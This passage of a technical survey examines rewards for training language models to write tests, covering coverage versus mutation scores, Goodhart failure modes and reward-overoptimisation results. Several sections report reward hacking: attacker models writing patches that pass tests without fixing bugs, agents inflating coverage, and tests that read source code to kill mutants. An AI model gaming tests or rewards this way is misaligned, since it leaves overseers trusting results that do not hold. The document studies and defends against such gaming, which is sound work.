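Code-A1 wrote more correct tests than self-play at every size, but its tests killed fewer mutants. It is slightly ahead on the researchers' main measure, which multiplies the two figures, mostly because it wrote more correct tests. Its tests may have killed fewer mutants partly because the reward trains the model to find one code writer's typical mistakes, while the mutants' small changes are spread across the whole program.

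The balance between validity and difficulty in the reward also matters. With the smallest model, rewarding only difficulty made training unstable and cut the combined measure from 7.1 to 3.9. Rewarding only validity led to trivial tests.

Code-A1's tests were also useful for training models to write code. The smallest model solved 56.8% of problems after training with Code-A1's tests and 56.2% after training with tests written by people, compared with 51.2% without training. The difference between the two trained results is too small to show that either source of tests is better.

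### Comparing the rewards on real bugs

None of these studies trains one copy of a model with a coverage reward and another with a mutation reward, then compares the two on real bugs. The table shows what each main study rewarded and what it measured.

| Method | Reward | Coverage | Mutation score | Wrong programs used to test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TestCTRL | Predicted line coverage | Yes | No | Real Java faults |
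| TestDecision | New lines, if the test is valid | Yes | Yes | Wrong solutions to programming problems |
| MIST-RL | New mutants | No | Yes | A model's solutions, indirectly |
| Ockhamareto | Mutants and valid tests, with a bonus for short suites | Yes | Yes | People's wrong competition entries |
| Code-A1 | Valid tests that a model's code fails | No | Yes | A model's solutions, indirectly |

TestDecision and Ockhamareto both report mutation scores on ULT with up to five tests per function, but the scores are not directly comparable. TestDecision trained a model on coverage, and its score rose from 33.8% to 57.1%. Ockhamareto trained models on mutants, and the smallest rose from 14.5% to 49.9%. TestDecision's model was larger than that one, the two studies used different functions from the benchmark, and only TestDecision marked the uncovered lines for the model. Huang and colleagues discuss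 TestDecision but did not include it in their experiments.

The wrong programs in these studies also differ from the bugs that matter most in practice. A wrong competition entry often fails on many inputs, and a test needs to find only one of them. Bugs that remain in widely used software have usually survived years of testing. Of the five, only TestCTRL was tested by its developers on faults from maintained projects, and they did not compare its coverage reward with a mutation reward.

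## What changes when coverage is optimised and not only measured

The best evidence that higher coverage goes with finding more bugs comes from comparisons of finished fuzzers. Training instead changes a model repeatedly, in whatever way raises coverage. A metric that ranks existing fuzzers well can still be a poor reward for this process.

### From ranking tools to scoring outputs

A ranking averages over many programs, which removes much of the luck. On FuzzBench, Madadi and colleagues found that agreement between coverage rankings and bug rankings rose from 0.16 when each ranking used one program to 0.63 when each used eight. A reward usually scores one output on one program. Training also does some averaging, because updates add up over thousands of outputs and errors due to luck tend to cancel. But if coverage overrates the same kind of test every time, the errors add up, and the model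 learns to write that kind of test.

Training can also produce behaviour that none of the compared tools showed. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true goal. They proved that useful unhackable proxies always exist when there are finitely many policies, but not when a policy can mix behaviours in any proportion. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which corrects a detail of the finite case, explains that in a large enough set of policies, every unhackable proxy is either trivial or ranks all policies exactly as the true goal does.

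An invented example shows why mixing matters.

| Tool | Branches per run | Bugs per run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 1 |
| B | 60 | 4 |
| C | 80 | 5 |

The three tools rank in the same order by coverage and by bugs found. But a model that behaves like A half the time and like C the other half averages 65 branches and 3 bugs, which is more coverage than B but fewer bugs. Training that moved a model from B's behaviour to this mixture would raise the reward and make the model worse at finding bugs. Comparing only A, B and C would not reveal this problem.

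The theorem shows that such a change exists for almost any proxy, but not that training will find it. Coverage-guided fuzzers give good reason to think that it often won't. These fuzzers already search for coverage, and their developers also compare designs by coverage. Even under this moderate optimisation pressure, the fuzzers' coverage rankings on half of a benchmark predict their bug rankings on the other half moderately well, which suggests that pursuing coverage doesn't quickly destroy its connection with bugs.

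The fuzzer comparisons strongly support rewarding coverage when a model only generates inputs and fixed sanitizers check the results. They give much weaker support when a model writes its own assertions, because no fuzzer in these comparisons could gain coverage by weakening its oracle. The rankings also do not show how many bugs the same fuzzers would find if they were guided less by coverage.

### Four ways a proxy fails

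Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop working once people optimise it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide it into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failures, which often occur together.

Regressional failure comes from noise. A test may have high coverage because it is good or because it happened to run a long stretch of harmless code, and choosing the highest score favours both. If the proxy is the goal plus independent noise that averages zero, and both follow bell curves, then

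expected goal = average goal + (proxy − average proxy) × Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance. Suppose test quality and noise both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A test with a coverage score of 3 then has an expected quality of 3 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.5, and luck accounts for the other half of its score. If the noise had three times the variance of the quality, the expected quality would be only 0.75.

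Under these assumptions, a higher score still means a better test on average. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the post in which Garrabrant first described the four types, therefore recommends picking the option with the highest proxy value when noise is the only problem, but expecting it to be worse than that value suggests.

Rare but very large errors in the proxy are more dangerous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that optimising too hard can be useless or harmful, depending on how often the gap between proxy and goal takes extreme values.

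For instance, suppose test quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and coverage measures it perfectly except that one test in a thousand gets 10 extra points for running a huge block of automatically generated code. The correlation between coverage and quality is 0.95. Choosing the test with the most coverage gives an average quality of about 2.3 when there are 100 tests, but only about 1.4 when there are 1,000, because the chosen test is then usually one that got the extra points. A high correlation over ordinary tests is therefore weak evidence that the tests with the very highest coverage are good.

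In extremal failure, the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes when the proxy is high. A model that raises coverage from 20% to 80% usually does so by testing more of the program's features. Near 100%, the remaining branches may mostly handle events such as a full disk, and reaching them may take long, artificial set-ups. Trying unusual values in code the tests already cover would often be a better use of the time. Past studies of suites with moderate coverage cannot show where this change happens.

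Causal failure occurs when the proxy and the goal rise together because of a shared cause that training does not affect. Careful developers tend to write tests that cover a lot of code and check the results properly, but rewarding a model for coverage does not make it careful. *Goodhart Taxonomy* compares this mistake to taking up basketball to grow taller.

According to the post, causal failure also disappears if one only chooses among existing options. That is one reason why Chen and colleagues' success in choosing among developers' existing tests by coverage may not carry over to training, which creates new tests. However, the relationship between coverage and fault detection is partly causal, since a test has to run faulty code to expose the fault.

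Adversarial failure requires a person or system with an incentive to raise the score. Manheim and Garrabrant give the story, possibly a legend, of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. A coverage reward likewise rewards a model for raising the number by any available means, including exploiting flaws in how the software measures it. Ordinary fuzzers rarely have this problem because they can only change inputs, but a coding agent may be able to change much more.

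### When every output reaches full coverage

A reward can also fail by giving every output the same score. Suppose a model writes eight test suites for a function with 40 branches, and every suite covers all 40. Their mutation scores are 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.4, 0.5, 0.55, 0.6 and 0.7. If coverage is the reward, every suite scores 1, which is also the group average, so every GRPO advantage is 0. The model learns nothing from the group, even though the best suite kills 3.5 times as many mutants as the worst. Rewarding the mutation score would give advantages from −0.25 to +0.25.

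If the suite with a mutation score of 0.7 instead covers only 39 branches, because it skips one that prints a debugging message, the average reward drops to about 0.997. The best suite then gets an advantage of −0.022 and the other seven get +0.003, so the update is small but makes the best suite less likely.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, magnifies the error. The standard deviation here is about 0.008, so the best suite's advantage becomes −2.65 and the others' becomes +0.38. Missing one debugging message then lowers the best suite's advantage as much as missing 36 of the 40 branches would.

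As a model improves, more of its groups will probably look like these two examples. Leaving out the division keeps trivial differences small, but there is still no signal when every test in a group has the same coverage.

### Measurements of over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how well a language model meets the true goal as it is optimised for a proxy. Having people judge every output would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences and used these as proxies.

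They optimised against each proxy in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by generating *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The true score usually rose at first and then fell. It followed these curves:

best of *n*: gain = *d* (α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gain = *d* (α − β ln *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. The constant α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit erodes. In the best-of-*n* formula, the gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, *d* = α/β. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-*n* formula to groups of up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed its predictions for groups of up to 60,000.

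These curves should not be applied directly to coverage, because a learned reward model can misjudge answers unlike those it has seen, while a compiler counts branches in much the same way for any test. Coverage is still an imperfect measure of bug finding, and methods such as TestCTRL, which reward predicted coverage, have both problems.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked at how the achievable gain depends on the data behind the proxy. They found that it grows roughly in proportion to

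√min(ln *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the allowed KL divergence. Once *K* exceeds ln *M*, further optimisation has little left to gain and may do harm. More data raises the ceiling only slowly. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in their experiment, raises it by about 40%.

The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true judge and up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 test questions. For the smallest proxy model, the square-root formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable score, and a formula using ln *M* without the square root explained 99.0%. The evidence that the ceiling rises slowly is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its exact shape.

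Coverage involves no training comparisons, so *M* has no direct equivalent. But coverage also contains limited information about which tests catch faults, and a test generator can use up that information. Even a perfect reward has diminishing returns. In the researchers' model, the gain cannot exceed √(2*K*) standard deviations of the true goal. Keeping the best of eight outputs corresponds to a *K* of about 1.2 and a limit of 1.55 standard deviations. Doubling that limit requires keeping the best of about 330.

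Optimising a proxy more strongly eventually lowers the true reward in only some cases. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran experiments in a wide range of small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. They paired random true rewards with proxies that ranged from nearly identical to unrelated, then optimised each proxy more and more strongly. The true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments.

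The researchers explain the drop geometrically. The possible policies form a many-sided solid, and training moves along its surface in the direction the proxy favours. The early moves usually help the true goal too, but the path can later reach an edge where the proxy and the true goal point towards different corners. A test generator may behave similarly. Learning to get past a program's first check helps with both coverage and bugs, but later the model may have to choose between reaching one more branch and trying harder values in the branches it already covers. The 19.3% drop was measured with random rewards in tiny environments and is not an estimate for coverage.

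Realistic proxies can fail more consistently. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true goal on the behaviour of some base policy, which is the behaviour the designer had in mind. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do. The paper covers traffic control, pandemic response, blood sugar regulation and training on human feedback. In all four settings, optimising the proxy broke the correlation and left the true reward lower than the base policy's. Because these are cases of known failure, they show how proxies break but can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

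This definition helps in interpreting the evidence on coverage, because every published correlation was measured on tests from a particular base policy. The correlations described earlier come from developers, random test generators and fuzzers, not from a language model partway through training. Anyone who wants to reward coverage should first measure how well it predicts faults on the model's own tests before training, and keep measuring as the model changes.

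Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that penalising a policy for moving away from the base policy can guarantee an improvement in the true goal, with less penalty needed when the correlation is stronger. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the usual KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a penalty that compares the situations the two policies reach as well as the actions they take, which did better in their experiments. For a test generator, either penalty limits the damage from a bad reward but also keeps the model closer to the tests it already writes.

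### How often coding environments reward wrong solutions

Many coding models learn from a reward for passing a task's tests. This is stricter than rewarding coverage because the program has to produce the right results on at least some inputs, but wrong solutions can still pass.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often this is possible on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A language model tried to write patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the developers' fix on further inputs and compared the results. This check showed that some of the supposed exploits were correct fixes.

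| Attacker | Tasks that accept a patch unlike the developers' fix | Tasks where the difference shows on an input from the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown any of the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is more reliable, since a patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be valid. All the tasks come from two projects, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. But the large difference between attackers suggests that a reward that seems safe with one model may not be safe with a stronger one.

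Tests may accept wrong fixes that models don't actually produce. Rajan also examined 873 solutions that had passed their tests, taken from a public set that other researchers had used to train a coding agent. On inputs described in the bug report, 19.4% behaved differently from the correct fix. A language model reviewed these cases and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. With a second model's review, the estimate ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%. The rate was 5.4% in another training set and 2.3% in a third. No person checked the models' judgments.

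Other audits that Rajan cites found similar problems. One found that 323 of 1,968 terminal-based tasks were exploitable. Another, TestJack, rejected 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks. After engineers spent 404 hours repairing or removing tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, Rajan's attacker still found exploits in 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

It is less clear how much damage these loopholes do during training. Rajan trained no models but mentions one experiment that tested this with GRPO on short Python problems and found a difference of only 0.20 percentage points on held-out problems. The audits are good evidence that a reward based on running code can be wrong, but they do not show how quickly a model learns to exploit it, and none tested a coverage reward.

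Rajan tried to repair the tasks by having a language model write new tests to catch the wrong patches. Of the 105 tests that ran properly, 65 failed on the correct fix. Many of the tests that passed on the correct fix caught none of the wrong patches. In 42 cases, a second language model predicted that such a test would catch a particular wrong patch, but in 16 of them the test missed the patch when run. A coverage reward that only requires a test to pass on the correct program would have rewarded any of those 16 that reached new code.

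### Signs that coverage has stopped tracking bugs

The clearest sign of a problem is that coverage keeps rising while an independent measure of fault detection does not. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a model trained on legal reasoning with a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the average proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. The correlation between the two over recent outputs also stayed near zero, so anyone tracking it could have seen that the model's legal reasoning was not improving.

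The same check for a test generator requires a set of programs with known faults that are not used in the reward. Developers can regularly run the model's latest tests on these programs and compare coverage with the number of faults caught. Several other measurements can help explain a problem, although a worrying result on any of them can also have a harmless cause.

| What happens during training | Possible problem | Possible harmless cause |
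|---|---|---|
| Coverage rises, but the tests catch no more known faults | The model reaches new code without testing it well | There are too few known faults to show a small gain |
| Tests kill a smaller share of the mutants they reach | Assertions are getting weaker | The newly reached code is harder to check |
| More groups have identical coverage | The reward no longer separates good tests from bad ones | The programs are easy and the tests are already good |
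| A few outputs have far more coverage than the rest | The model has found a flaw in the measurement | The model has just passed a difficult check |

The second measurement is the normalised score that Inozemtseva and Holmes used. The ordinary mutation score tends to rise with coverage, so it may not fall when the assertions get worse.

A falling correlation between coverage and faults caught may only mean that the tests now reach similar amounts of code, so developers should also estimate how many more faults the tests catch for each extra point of coverage. If that number falls towards zero, further training on coverage is unlikely to help.

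Reading the outputs helps to catch cheating but is unreliable. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, built a set of 517 records of coding agents' work, about half of which contain cheating, including attempts to inflate test coverage. The best model they tested, GPT-5.2, had a detection score of 45% when given one record at a time and 63% when given several to compare. Newer models may do better, but the difference suggests that reviewers should look at outputs in groups.

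The timing of these measurements also matters. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that extremal failure can arrive "with little or no warning", because behaviour changes sharply once optimisation goes far enough. Comparing a model only before and after training can miss this change. If fault detection rises from 30% to 60% and then falls to 45%, the comparison shows an improvement, although an earlier version of the model was much better.

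## Other signals to reward and how to combine them with coverage

Once coverage stops separating good tests from bad ones, developers need another signal to reward. They could reward tests for killing mutants, finding planted bugs, reaching finer-grained coverage, or finding confirmed real bugs. As with coverage, the questions for each signal are whether it correlates with finding real bugs, how soon it saturates, whether a model can game it, and what resources it takes to measure.

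### Mutants and real faults

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, used 357 real faults from five Java programs. For each developer-written test that exposed a fault, they compared the test suite with and without that test, which gave 480 comparisons.

| Effect of the fault-exposing test on statement coverage | Comparisons | It also killed new mutants | New mutants killed on average |
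|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage rose | 222 | 94% | 28 |
| Coverage stayed the same | 258 | 59% | 2 |

Overall, the mutation score rose in 75% of the comparisons and statement coverage in only 46%. A reward for newly killed mutants would therefore have gone to many useful tests that get no coverage reward. But tests that reached new code killed 14 times as many new mutants as tests that did not, so a reward based on the number of kills still strongly favours tests that reach new code.

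For 95 of the faults (27%), none of the tests that exposed the fault killed a new mutant. Just and colleagues examined these by hand and concluded that better mutation tools could imitate about a third of them. For example, in one fault the code looked for the first dot in a name instead of the last. Most of the others involved a wrong algorithm, which a single small change can't reproduce.

The researchers also generated 35,141 test suites with three tools. On four of the five programs, mutation score correlated significantly more strongly with catching the real fault than statement coverage did.

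Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) reached a less favourable result in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* They drew test suites from large pools of tests for 231 Java faults and 68 C faults. When suites varied in size, most correlations between mutation score and catching the fault were between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of the same size, they fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

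Chen and colleagues' objections to fixing suite size apply here too, so the lower figures don't show that mutants are useless. Papadakis and colleagues also compared the 10% of suites with the highest mutation scores with random suites of the same size. The top suites were significantly more likely to catch 138 of the Java faults, by an average of 11 percentage points, and 59 of the C faults, by an average of 46 points. For the other 40% of Java faults, a high mutation score made no clear difference.

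The weak correlations may be due to irrelevant mutants. For half of the faults, at least one mutant was killed by nearly the same tests that caught the fault, but fewer than 1% of all mutants behaved like this. Counting every mutant equally therefore mostly rewards kills that have little to do with any particular real fault.

Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no correct test can kill them. For example, removing a check for a saved result may make a function slower without changing its answers. No algorithm can identify all of these equivalent mutants. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (Görz, Mathis and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that 10% to 23% of mutants are equivalent.

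Equivalent mutants should do little harm in GRPO. They lower the mutation score of every suite for a program by the same proportion, so they don't change which suite in a group scores highest. Cheating is a bigger concern, because a Python test can read the source code of the function it calls and fail if the text has changed. Such a test would kill every mutant, equivalent or not, without checking what the function does, so developers would have to block it.

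Mutation score also saturates, though later than coverage. On 100 random functions, Huang and colleagues looked for the point after which further tests killed few extra mutants. That point came at a median of three tests but ranged from one to fourteen, and neither a function's length nor its complexity predicted it. Mutation score also takes more computation than coverage, even when developers prepare the mutants in advance.

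### Why fuzzers kill few mutants

Mutants are less useful as a reward when a model generates only inputs and the oracle detects only crashes. Görz and colleagues made 141,278 mutants of code from OSS-Fuzz projects and tested four fuzzers on them. Each fuzzer first spent 48 hours raising coverage on the original program. The researchers ran the resulting inputs on the mutants, then gave the fuzzer another hour on each group of surviving mutants.

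AFL++ did best, but it killed only 8.8% of the mutants. It never reached 69% of them, and it killed 28.3% of those it reached. Adding AddressSanitizer raised the kill rate among reached mutants to 34.2%. Longer runs hardly helped. The fuzzers ran for another 24 hours on each of 690 surviving mutants and killed three.

The researchers examined 100 of the surviving mutants by hand. They judged that 84 changed the program's behaviour in ways a crash oracle would probably miss, 11 were equivalent to the original, and five might cause a crash. Better inputs with the same oracle could therefore have killed only about one in twenty.

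Coverage already captures most of what a crash-based mutation reward would measure. Of the mutants that the four fuzzers killed, 97.5% were killed by inputs generated on the original program, before the fuzzers ran on any mutants. However, none of these fuzzers targets likely bugs, so a model trained to kill mutants might do better.

Görz and colleagues suggest comparing each mutant's behaviour with the original's instead of waiting for a crash. On the ticket function, an input generator would get credit for trying a non-member aged 65, because the versions with ">" and ">=" return different prices for that input. This works in training, where the original program is available, but finding an unknown bug of this kind would still require an oracle that gives the correct price.

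The mutants were fairly realistic. For 71 of 100 recent entries in the public vulnerability catalogue, one of the study's mutations would have reintroduced the vulnerability, though sometimes it would also have broken other things.

Evaluating one fuzzer took about four years of processor time, even though the researchers cut the number of runs by a factor of 3.8 by putting several mutations into one copy of the program when no input ran more than one of them. The same method could reduce the computation needed for a mutation reward, because a suite that passes on a combined copy has usually killed none of the mutants in it.

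### Seeded bugs

Developers can automatically plant more serious bugs, which cause crashes and serve as known targets. But if the planted bugs share an obvious pattern, a model can learn the pattern instead of learning to test.

LAVA, an early tool for planting bugs, adds code that crashes when certain input bytes equal a particular number. Fuzzers can find many of these bugs by copying numbers from the program into their inputs. According to *A Feature-Oriented Corpus for Understanding, Evaluating and Improving Fuzz Testing* (2019), techniques that follow a simple pattern find every bug in LAVA-M, a widely used set of programs made with LAVA.

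Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with planted bugs, using more than 83 years of processor time. Three of the original programs also contained a total of 50 known real bugs, and the fuzzers found none of them. In one version of the network tool tcpdump, which had 28 of those real bugs, they found 59 of 76 planted ones. Bundt and colleagues explain that the planted bugs were much closer to the code that ordinary inputs run. Rewarding a model for finding planted bugs could therefore teach it very little about finding real ones.

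FixReverter plants more realistic bugs by undoing the kind of change that developers make to fix a vulnerability. Zhang, Patterson and colleagues (2022), in *FixReverter*, studied 814 fixes and based three patterns on 170 of them. The most common pattern is a check that makes a function stop early if a pointer is empty. The tool works in four steps:

1. It finds code that looks like one of the three kinds of fix.
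2. It analyses the program to see whether removing the check could lead to a crash.
3. It removes or weakens the check.
4. It discards bugs that the fuzzer's starting files already trigger.

The researchers planted 7,910 bugs in ten programs and ran five fuzzers on each program three times, for 24 hours each time. Together the fuzzers reached 24% of the bugs and met the triggering condition for 8%. In these runs, 219 bugs (2.8%) caused a crash without needing another planted bug. Nobody knows how many of the rest could ever cause a crash.

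| Fuzzer | Bugs reached | Bugs triggered | Bugs that crashed the program alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL++ | 1,763 | 545 | 146 |
| Eclipser | 1,595 | 486 | 139 |
| AFL | 1,472 | 437 | 120 |
| libFuzzer | 1,436 | 410 | 115 |
| FairFuzz | 1,356 | 409 | 108 |

The fuzzers rank in the same order by all three counts, which supports using coverage to compare them across many programs. On a single program, the order can be very different. On the colour-management library lcms, libFuzzer reached the fewest planted bugs but triggered crashes from the most.

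FixReverter's bugs are harder to game than LAVA's, but a model could still learn to look for missing pointer checks. The three patterns also leave out most kinds of vulnerability, as well as errors like the wrong ticket price. When many bugs were planted at once, 221 combinations caused crashes that none of the bugs in them caused alone, so for a reward it would be simpler to plant one bug per copy of the program.

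### Finer kinds of coverage

A finer coverage measure can detect a useful test that edge coverage misses. Context-sensitive coverage counts an edge separately for each function that leads to it. Data-flow coverage records how values move through the program, and some versions record the values themselves. For the faulty ticket function, a record of ages would distinguish a non-member aged 65 from one aged 30. It would also distinguish 31 from 32, so a fuzzer might save a hundred inputs that all test much the same thing.

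Experiments with finer measures have had mixed results. *Registered Report*, which evaluates AFL's features one by one, compared plain edge coverage with AFL's usual measure, which also counts how often each edge is executed. AFL's developer had found that the counts helped on GNU patch, but plain edge coverage often did better on FuzzBench. The study recommends using both measures.

The experiments with rarity rewards described earlier suggest that finer features may help only if the fuzzer can choose well among the many inputs it saves.

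*Be sensitive and collaborative* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2019) combined several coverage measures. On a set of programs written for a DARPA contest, the combination matched the results of Driller, a fuzzer that also solves for inputs that satisfy a program's conditions, and used less computing power.

Recording more detail also slows each run. *Beyond Edge Coverage* (2026) describes a tool that records values as they pass between functions in an operating system kernel. Recording each value takes about 20 nanoseconds, but programs make so many calls that requests to the kernel took 66% longer.

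Finer coverage can delay saturation, but it doesn't address weak assertions. A test that passes for any price gets the same data-flow coverage as one that passes only for the right price.

*Registered Report* also found that scoring inputs with a fixed measure of quality did not, on its own, help AFL, and that keeping inputs that do something new remained the best method. This favours rewarding a test generator for new coverage rather than total coverage.

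### Confirmed bugs in real programs

Confirmed bugs are closest to the real goal, but they are so rare that most GRPO groups would provide no signal.

Counting crashes instead would give more frequent rewards, but one bug can cause thousands of crashes. In the FixReverter experiment, libFuzzer's runs on two harnesses for the XML library libxml2 produced more than 150,000 crashing inputs, compared with a few hundred in other runs. A model rewarded for each crash could learn to keep triggering one easy bug.

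Grouping crashes by the functions called just before them helps count distinct bugs, but one bug can produce several groups and two bugs can end up in the same one. Tracing each crash to the fix that stopped it, as Klees and colleagues did, is more reliable but only works for bugs that developers have already fixed. For planted bugs, FixReverter identifies which ones caused a crash by rerunning the input with different combinations of the bugs it triggered enabled.

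A crash may also come from a mistake in the test. Many C functions expect a valid pointer and crash if given a null one. A model that writes its own calls could earn rewards from almost any C library by passing null pointers, although the library's developers would reject the bug reports. AutoTest avoids this by counting a failure only if the inputs meet the routine's stated requirements. Most libraries state these requirements only in documentation, so a person or another model has to check whether the test violated them.

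Developers should also confirm each crash outside the software that the model can influence. Görz and colleagues reran crashing inputs on clean copies of the original program and the mutant, so a fuzzer could not gain anything just by reporting a crash.

### Building a combined reward

The easiest way to use confirmed bugs in training is to take bugs that already have fixes, or to plant new ones. The model gets the faulty version, and the scoring software keeps the correct version hidden. The reward has four parts.

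**Validity.** *V* is 1 if the test passes on the correct version every time it runs and respects the program's interface, and 0 otherwise. For the ticket function, a test that expects a non-member aged 65 to pay 20 gets a *V* of 0, even though it passes on the version the model sees.

**New coverage**, *C*, is the share of previously uncovered branches that the test reaches in the faulty version. Developers could give extra weight to rarely reached branches, as CovRL does with rare edges.

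**New mutants.** *M* is the share of surviving mutants of the correct version that the test kills.

**New bugs.** *B* is the number of distinct known bugs that the test exposes and no earlier test in its suite does. A test exposes a bug if it fails on the faulty version.

reward = *V* × (*w* × *C* + (1 − *w*) × *M* + 2 × *B*)

Here *w*, a number from 0 to 1, sets the balance between coverage and mutants. Those two terms add up to at most 1, so a valid test that exposes a new bug always scores higher than one that doesn't.

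Masud and colleagues recommend a similar structure for test generation and fuzzing, with correct execution as a constraint and coverage as additional guidance. They also describe Posterior-GRPO, a code-generation method that rewards good reasoning only if the resulting code works.

Suppose the suite for the ticket function already has one test, which checks that a non-member aged 30 pays exactly 20. Two of the four branch outcomes are still uncovered. Five mutants of the correct version also survive:

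- line 3 gives the discount only at exactly 65
- line 4 sets the price to 0 instead of 10
- line 4 is missing
- line 7 sets the price to 0 instead of 5
- line 7 is missing

The model then writes three candidates for the next test. The vague test uses a member aged 70 and checks only that the price is above zero. The exact test checks that a non-member aged 70 pays 10, and the boundary test checks that a non-member aged 65 pays 10.

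| Candidate | New branches | Mutants killed | Exposes the bug | Coverage reward | Combined, *w* = 0.8 | Combined, *w* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague test | 2 of 2 | 1 of 5 | No | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Exact test | 1 of 2 | 3 of 5 | No | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Boundary test | 0 of 2 | 2 of 5 | Yes | 0.00 | 2.08 | 2.30 |

The coverage reward ranks the vague test first and the boundary test last. In a GRPO group of these three, the boundary test would get an advantage of −0.5, so training would make the generator less likely to produce the only test that finds the bug. With the combined reward and *w* = 0.25, the ranking reverses and the boundary test's advantage is +1.21.

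Ranking by mutants alone would have put the exact test first, because it catches the version that gives the discount only at 65. With the bug term, the boundary test ranks first. In most groups, however, no test will expose a bug, and the ranking will depend on *w*. The exact test ranks above the vague one whenever *w* is below about 0.44.

The validity gate can make rewards sparse for a weak model. If 28% of its tests are valid, about 7% of groups of eight will contain no valid test, but if only 5% are valid, about 66% will. Graded penalties, like CovRL's for different kinds of error, would still give the model something to learn from in those groups.

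### Moving weight away from coverage

The best value of *w* probably falls as a suite grows. The first few tests can still reach a lot of new code, while later ones often have little left to reach. Developers could set *w* from the discovery probability *D*, the chance that the next valid test reaches new code:

*w* = *D* / (*D* + 0.1)

If 40% of tests at some point in a suite reach new code, *w* is 0.8, and if one in 30 does, *w* is 0.25. The table uses these two values.

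A single group is too small to estimate *D* reliably, so developers would need many recent suites for the same program. They should count tests that reach new code, not new branches, for the reason Lee and Böhme give when they correct the Good-Turing estimate. Every output in a group should have the same *w*, so that a model cannot change the weights in its own favour.

A low *D* can also mean that the generator is stuck, in which case reaching new code is still worth rewarding. Setting a minimum for *w*, say 0.1, would keep some of that reward.

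Some evidence supports the direction of this shift. When Chen and colleagues compared ways of choosing among developers' existing tests, the best method used coverage until it stopped increasing and then used mutants. The formula for *w* is only a proposal, though, and none of the training experiments described earlier tested such a shift. Some of the other parts have more evidence.

| Part | Closest evidence | Still untested |
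|---|---|---|
| Valid tests with new coverage | TestDecision's model caught more mutants and wrong solutions after training | How much of the gain came from coverage |
| New mutants | MIST-RL killed more mutants when it rewarded only new kills | Whether the gain carries over to real bugs |
| Bugs and coverage together | RLF found more vulnerabilities with both than with either alone | Whether this works for language models that write tests |
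| All the terms with these weights | None | Whether the combination beats a simpler reward |

Masud and colleagues warn that results can be sensitive to the weight given to each signal and that signals can conflict. For example, a test that kills several mutants with one exact assertion is more likely to be invalid than a vague test of the same code.

### Keeping evaluation bugs out of the reward

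Bugs that count towards the reward can't show whether the model has become better at finding bugs in general, because it may have learned those particular bugs or a pattern they share. For instance, a model trained on FixReverter's bugs could do very well on new bugs from the same tool just by trying null pointers.

Developers should therefore keep whole projects and whole kinds of bug out of training, as well as individual bugs. Huang and colleagues did part of this by removing every evaluation task from their training data. They also tested the model on incorrect competition entries written by people, after training it with only mutants.

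Using the evaluation bugs to choose *w* or the size of the bug term would leak information in the same way, so those choices require a separate set of bugs. Real bugs that developers fixed after the cutoff of the model's original training data would make the best final test, because that data cannot contain the fixes.

### Should coverage have any weight?

Huang and colleagues gave coverage no weight, partly because it correlates closely with mutation score but is a weaker measure. Their model's coverage rose anyway. In the ticket example, setting *w* to 0 would also remove the credit the vague test gets for running code it barely checks.

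The case for keeping coverage is stronger when mutants or bugs give little feedback. An input generator with a crash oracle kills very few mutants, but it earns coverage reward as soon as it reaches new code. Coverage also takes one run of the tests to measure instead of hundreds, and it is less noisy than bug counts, as the FuzzBench rankings showed.

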